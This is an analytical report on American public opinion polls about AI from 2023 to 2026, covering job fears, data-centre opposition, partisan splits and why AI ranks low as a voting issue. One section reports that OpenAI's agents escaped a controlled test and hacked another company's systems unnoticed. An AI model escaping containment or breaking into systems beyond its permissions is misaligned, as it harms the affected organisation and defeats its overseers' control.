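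Trippenbach and colleagues looked at online searches around several prominent warnings, including the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, the Center for AI Safety's statement that year and the 2023 international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. But general concern rose sharply around the time of most of these warnings, so searches for these phrases are a poor guide to how worried people are. Constant coverage also probably doesn't explain the lack of searches in spring 2023, because heavy coverage of chatbots had begun only a few months earlier.

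Searches for "AI regulation" finally rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. This rise, after nearly three years of heavy AI coverage, is evidence against the claim that people had stopped noticing AI events altogether. Charts of search interest usually show each week relative to the highest point, so a spike like this can hide earlier, smaller rises.

General search interest also kept growing. The University of South Carolina's report describes a sustained rise in worldwide searches for "artificial intelligence" and "ChatGPT", especially from early 2023. In the United States, searches for ChatGPT overtook searches for Facebook in 2025. Searches for ChatGPT partly measure use, because many people reach a website by searching for its name, but the public doesn't seem to have tired of the subject.

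The people most likely to feel saturated are probably those who follow AI for a living. Eileen Yam, Pew's director of science and society research, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, that she read 17 headlines about AI a day and felt "a little saturated". But in her own polling of the public, about 36% thought people described AI's importance about right, and another 36% thought people understated it. That leaves at most 28% who could have thought people overstated it, and some of those were probably unsure.

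### How can people fear AI and still rank it low?

The gap between worry and priority is clearest in Jain's mid-2026 poll of 3,008 voters, where 27% thought extinction from AI likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain also found that 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue. That leaves only about 2% who did both, so the share giving AI priority among people who thought extinction likely was roughly

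2 / 27 ≈ 7%.

Among everyone else it was

(6 − 2) / 73 ≈ 5%.

Because of rounding, the first figure could be from about 4% to 11%. Even so, thinking that AI will probably end humanity seems to have made voters at most slightly more likely to call AI a top issue.

Some respondents may not have meant their answers about extinction seriously, since these answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. But those who did could still have good reasons to vote on other issues. A nurse might think AI will destroy humanity in 80 years and still vote based on whether she can afford childcare this year. She might also see no difference between the parties on AI, or doubt that any politician could do much about it.

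Discussing the results, Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that they said were already most exposed to AI. Jain compared this with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationally, would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

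Trippenbach and colleagues offered the more psychological explanation that people avoid reminders of their own death and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. When they tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about extinction mobilised people least, and those about jobs and children mobilised them most. They argue for campaigns built on those everyday themes, so the conclusions suit their purpose, but the results are consistent with Jain's poll.

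Rankings may also hide some concern about AI under other headings. Someone who expects a chatbot to take his job might answer "unemployment", and someone who blames data centres for her electricity bill might answer "the cost of living". EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI in one survey, while 72% of people in another opposed an AI data centre in their community. Fear of losing work to AI can't add much to Gallup's figures, because only 1% to 3% named unemployment or jobs in any month of 2026. More people named the cost of living, but the answers can't be separated to show how many were about data centres.

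Competition for attention explains well why AI ranks so low, but it poorly explains why answers to direct questions stayed flat, because a pollster who asks about AI has already brought it to the person's attention. In October 2026, a few weeks before an election in which the economy was the top issue, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

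Crowded attention could still keep direct answers flat, because people who are busy with other things may miss news that would have worried them and so give the same answer as last year. Yam noted that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds, and that a third of adults weren't sure whether it would benefit or harm them personally. This may partly explain why so many people haven't noticed particular advances. It doesn't explain why concern didn't rise as more people heard a lot about AI.

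Worry about an issue can also rise while the issue ranks low. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

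## What made concern rise when it did rise?

Growing fear for jobs is the best-supported cause of the rises in concern about AI, but it doesn't explain all of them. Opposition to data centres also grew quickly in the first half of 2026, although respondents in the same surveys became no gloomier about AI in general. The news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test that summer, and the warnings from AI companies in September, came after most of the recorded rises.

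### When did concern rise?

Repeated polls can show that concern rose between two surveys, but not exactly when. The table lists the main rises since 2024, then three questions whose answers stayed about level.

| Question | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI will have negative effects on society | 34%, Dec 2024 | 47%, Jun 2025 | +13 |
| Pew Research Center: AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64%, Aug 2024 | 71%, Jun 2026 | +7 |
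| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 56%, Apr 2025 | 70%, Mar 2026 | +14 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44%, Apr 2025 | 55%, Mar 2026 | +11 |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31%, 2025 | 39%, May 2026 | +8 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9%, Feb–Mar 2026 | 60.6%, Jun–Jul 2026 | +12 |
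| YouGov: AI will reduce the number of US jobs | Similar, Sep 2025 | 63%, Feb 2026 | Not significant |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9%, Feb–Mar 2026 | 39.5%, Jun–Jul 2026 | −2 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55%, Mar 2026 | 53%, Sep 2026 | −2 |

The biggest rise was in the share of people who thought AI would reduce job opportunities, which grew by 14 points between 2025 and 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%, and the share expecting little difference fell from 24% to 18%. The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the 2025 survey was about as precise, the 14-point rise is about three times as large as chance would usually produce.

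A YouGov poll helps narrow down when the rise happened. YouGov (2026) reported that in mid-February, 63% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, a share not significantly different from that in September 2025. If Quinnipiac's respondents changed their minds around the same time as YouGov's, most of the 14-point rise must have come before September 2025 or in the month between the February and March polls. The earlier period is more likely because it was longer. But YouGov's other polls found workers' pessimism about their own industries at a low in June 2025, so even this rough date is uncertain.

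Expectations of harm then seem to have stopped rising for a while. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who said AI would do more harm than good in their lives did not change significantly between March and September 2026. The Annenberg surveys also found no increase in general pessimism between spring and summer.

An event that came before a rise in concern may not have caused it. Between May 2025 and May 2026, Americans also became much gloomier about the economy, and a war with Iran began. A worsening national mood could have raised several of these figures at once, even if nothing about AI had changed.

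### Fear for jobs

Fear of job losses fits the 2026 rises in concern well. In both the Quinnipiac and Gallup polls, people became more pessimistic about jobs over the same period in which they became more likely to expect harm from AI. But in each case both changes appeared in the same survey, so the polls can't show which came first. People who came to dislike AI for another reason may also be more willing to believe that it will destroy jobs.

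Differences between age groups are better evidence. In Pew Research Center's surveys, job pessimism rose most between August 2024 and June 2026 among adults under 30, followed by those aged 30 to 49, the oldest group and people aged 50 to 64. The changes in general concern come in exactly the same order. Four groups can come in

4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24

different orders, so if the two changes had nothing to do with each other, they would match like this about one time in 24. That is suggestive, but each group is small enough that sampling error could have swapped the two oldest ones. It also leaves a puzzle, since people aged 50 to 64 became slightly more pessimistic about jobs and much less concerned about AI.

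Gallup's polls show a similar link among young adults. The share of people under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year, while the share expecting more jobs fell from 14% to 5%. The same age group had the largest rise in the belief that AI does more harm than good. Pessimism about jobs also rose by nine points among people aged 45 to 59, so the change wasn't limited to people looking for their first job.

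Workers also became more worried about their own jobs, though most were still not concerned. In the Quinnipiac polls, the share of employed people concerned that AI might make their job obsolete was no higher in April 2025 than in May 2023, but then rose to 30%. In 2026, 48% of workers were not concerned at all, down from 56% a year earlier.

The pessimism extended beyond the office workers whose tasks chatbots do best. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern about AI was job losses, including his own. He imagined self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night.

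People also did not report that AI was affecting them more. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI had a lot of impact or some impact on their daily lives was 53% in April 2025 and 50% a year later. The rise in job fears seems to have come from what people expected to happen or heard about other people, rather than from a growing sense that AI had already changed their own lives.

Job fears can't explain every change in concern. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Gallup's respondents who saw AI as harmful on balance fell by nine points, while the share expecting job losses stayed at 75%. The first big rise in concern on YouGov's society question came in early 2025, as workers were becoming less pessimistic about their own industries. In Pew's surveys, job pessimism rose seven points while concern about AI in daily life barely changed.

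### Data centres and electricity bills

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether they would support or oppose new data centres in their area, first between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and again between June 16 and July 19. About 1,300 people answered each survey, and 1,241 answered both.

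Interviewing the same people twice makes the estimate of a change more precise. For two equally precise surveys in which people's answers have a correlation of *r*, the margin of error for the change shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*). On data centres the correlation was 0.55, and treating the surveys as separate samples gives a margin of about 4.9 points, so the smaller margin should be roughly

4.9 × √(1 − 0.55) ≈ 3.3 points.

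The Annenberg Public Policy Center's own calculation, which uses only the people it interviewed twice, gives about 3.6.

Among those people, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16). The share of all respondents who were strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. The 12.5-point rise is the best documented in any of these polls, because it is large, recent and can't result from interviewing different people.

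General pessimism about AI didn't rise along with opposition to data centres. Among the people interviewed twice, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years fell by 1.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3. The data are therefore compatible with a small increase in pessimism, but not with one close to the increase in opposition to data centres.

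If anger about data centres were spreading to AI as a whole, it should have shown up here, unless the effect takes longer than four months. The data centre question didn't mention AI, and some people may oppose a data centre for the same reasons they would oppose a warehouse or a motorway. Taking part in the spring survey may also have made people pay more attention to news about data centres. But that survey also covered AI in general, and people's views on that hardly changed.

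Electricity bills are a plausible reason for the opposition. In the Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 65% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Quinnipiac then read the opponents three possible reasons, and 72% agreed that electricity costs were one of theirs, compared with 64% for water use and 41% for noise. That makes

0.65 × 72% ≈ 47%

of all adults who opposed a data centre at least partly because of electricity costs.

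This figure probably overstates how many people had bills in mind beforehand, because people can easily agree with a reason an interviewer has just suggested. When Annenberg asked at about the same time how AI would affect household utility costs over the next ten years, 38% expected a negative impact and 26% weren't sure.

Higher bills did come before the rise in opposition. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, which describes a 2025 poll by the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), noted that new data centres in rural areas had already raised utility costs and made power less reliable there. Bills may therefore have helped turn people against data centres in 2026. They are a much weaker explanation for the rise in general concern, most of which seems to have happened before opposition to data centres jumped.

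### Escaped agents and warnings from AI companies

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, at first without either company knowing. The article also reports that in September a researcher left the AI company Anthropic because he feared that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist there, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. By the middle of the month, leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

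None of this can have caused the rises that Quinnipiac had found by March and Gallup by May, or the rise in job pessimism that Pew had found by June. It could have caused further rises in September, but the evidence for those is mixed.

The Reuters article reported an Ipsos poll, completed on September 20, in which 39% of Americans said AI was having a negative impact on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest level since Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so chance could easily explain the rise. The series was also only six months old, which makes a "new high" less significant than it sounds in the headline. The figure had room to rise, since only 11% said AI was having a positive impact and about half were unsure or gave no answer.

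In the same poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight, and 55% thought slowing down would be a good thing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Many people were therefore worried just after these warnings, but without an earlier measurement we can't tell whether the warnings caused the worry.

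A poll from October has the same limitation, since there doesn't seem to be an earlier result for the same question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly, based on interviews with 2,140 people from NORC's random panel between September 24 and 28. The closest comparison is Pew Research Center's February survey, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly.

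Unlike the September poll, Pew's offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. In the September poll, more people than in Pew's said the pace was about right (27% compared with 19%) or too slow (8% compared with 2%). Most of the people who would have told Pew they weren't sure probably chose one of those answers, which would mean that the share worried about speed had hardly changed. That share had been even higher, at 71%, among YouGov's volunteers in May. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that 51% in the YouGov poll were pessimistic about AI's effects on society.

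In Quinnipiac's September poll, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was about the same as in March. This is the clearest evidence that the warnings had little effect on everyday expectations. But that question isn't a good test of fear that AI might escape human control, because someone can be alarmed by a story about agents hacking a company and still think a chatbot will do her more good than harm.

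The warnings may have changed few minds partly because people don't trust those who gave them. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But people may take a warning more seriously if it comes from someone who stands to lose money by giving it.

Worry seems to have risen in Britain around the same time. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its results to a series of warnings about AI that week. A similar rise in Britain would make American politics, including the midterm elections and President Trump, a less likely explanation. But the poll was taken in the week of the warnings, so it doesn't show whether the rise had begun before them.

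### Party politics

Politics fits some of the rises better than the warnings do. President Trump took office in January 2025, between YouGov's December 2024 poll and its much more negative June 2025 poll. He later opposed slowing AI development because he feared China would gain an advantage. Democrats had reason to become warier of a technology his administration was promoting.

The parties were still fairly close in 2025. In the EPIC poll, 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans thought AI would hurt the US economy more than it helped, and 30% and 23% thought it would hurt them personally more than it helped. By late September 2026, Labow found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The two polls' questions differ too much to measure how much the gap grew, but Pew's repeated question also shows that Democrats have become more concerned than Republicans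 since 2025.

Concern that AI could end humanity has also split by political ideology. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in the later poll, apparently from September 2026. Conservatives' concern should have risen too if the news about escaped agents had frightened people regardless of their politics.

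Conservatives' concern may have fallen and risen again between the two readings. Among Americans as a whole, concern about extinction fell by about ten points between 2023 and late 2024 and then recovered. If conservatives followed the same path, their concern also rose after 2024, but only back to where it had started. Liberals' concern rose well above its earlier level, and politics could help to explain that additional rise.

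However, Republicans also became more negative on several questions. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centres rose by 15 points among Republicans, from 39% to 54%, and by 12 points among Democrats. Gallup found that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest fall of any political group. Neither change appears to result from people following their party's leaders.

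Most Americans don't seem to see AI as an issue that belongs to one party. When asked in the September poll which party would handle it better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that 67% disapproved of how Trump was dealing with AI, so the disapproval must have extended well beyond committed Democrats.

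A more general distrust of the people in charge may matter as much as party. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that the people and organisations leading AI development didn't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. The share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%, and only 5% felt represented in both years. Many people who had no opinion about the AI industry in 2025 seem to have formed a negative one. Distrust of businesses rose especially sharply among young adults. In Gallup's polls, the share of people under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

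### What the explanations for the plateau predicted

If daily use had been keeping concern down, concern should have stayed level or fallen as more people started using AI. Use did spread quickly in 2025, both in people's personal lives and at work. NORC found that the share who never used AI at work fell from 58% to 45% between April and November. Over nearly the same period, Quinnipiac found that the share using AI to research topics rose from 37% to 51%, while the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points. This simple version of the habituation explanation therefore fails. Use might still have limited the rise in concern, but something else would have to explain why concern rose.

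The Annenberg surveys break down expected harm by how often people used AI. In the spring, 46% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 34% of heavy users. By the summer, the share had risen to 54% among non-users and fallen to 29% among heavy users, widening the gap from 12 points to 25. Among light users, it fell from 47% to 40%. At first glance, people who used AI were becoming less worried while those who didn't were becoming more worried.

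But people had moved between the groups. The share who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%, perhaps partly because schools and universities had closed for the summer. If some people stopped using AI because they had turned against it, their move would have made non-users look more negative and the remaining users look more positive, even if using AI had calmed no one. The groups are also small enough that chance could explain the change in the gap between them.

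Opposition to data centres rose about as quickly among heavy AI users as among non-users. It went from 48% to 60% among people who used AI almost every day, and from 53% to 64% among people who didn't use it.

If people had instead grown tired of AI news, as the novelty-fatigue explanation holds, they should have paid less attention in 2026 and reacted less to whatever happened. There is a little evidence that attention fell. In the Annenberg surveys, the share who had heard "a great deal" about AI slipped from 27% to 23% between the spring and the summer. Yet more than two-thirds of Americans said in September that they were following the news about calls for a slowdown, which would be surprising if the public had lost interest.

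Someone who believes in novelty fatigue could reply that it applies only to new products, and that people may barely notice another chatbot but still react to a higher electricity bill or the prospect of losing their job. The rises of 2026 are consistent with this narrower claim, since they seem to have had more to do with AI's consequences than with particular releases. But narrowed this way, the explanation no longer predicts that concern will stay flat, only that product launches won't raise it.

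Opinions of AI worsened in 2026, even though the Iran war, high prices and an election campaign were all competing with AI for attention. Gallup found more people seeing net harm from AI than a year earlier, and opposition to data centres rose by 12 points in four months during the war. Attention saturation should have been strongest that year, and if it had left no room for worry about AI, answers to direct questions should have changed little. AI did stay near the bottom of the list when people named the country's most important problem, as saturation would predict.
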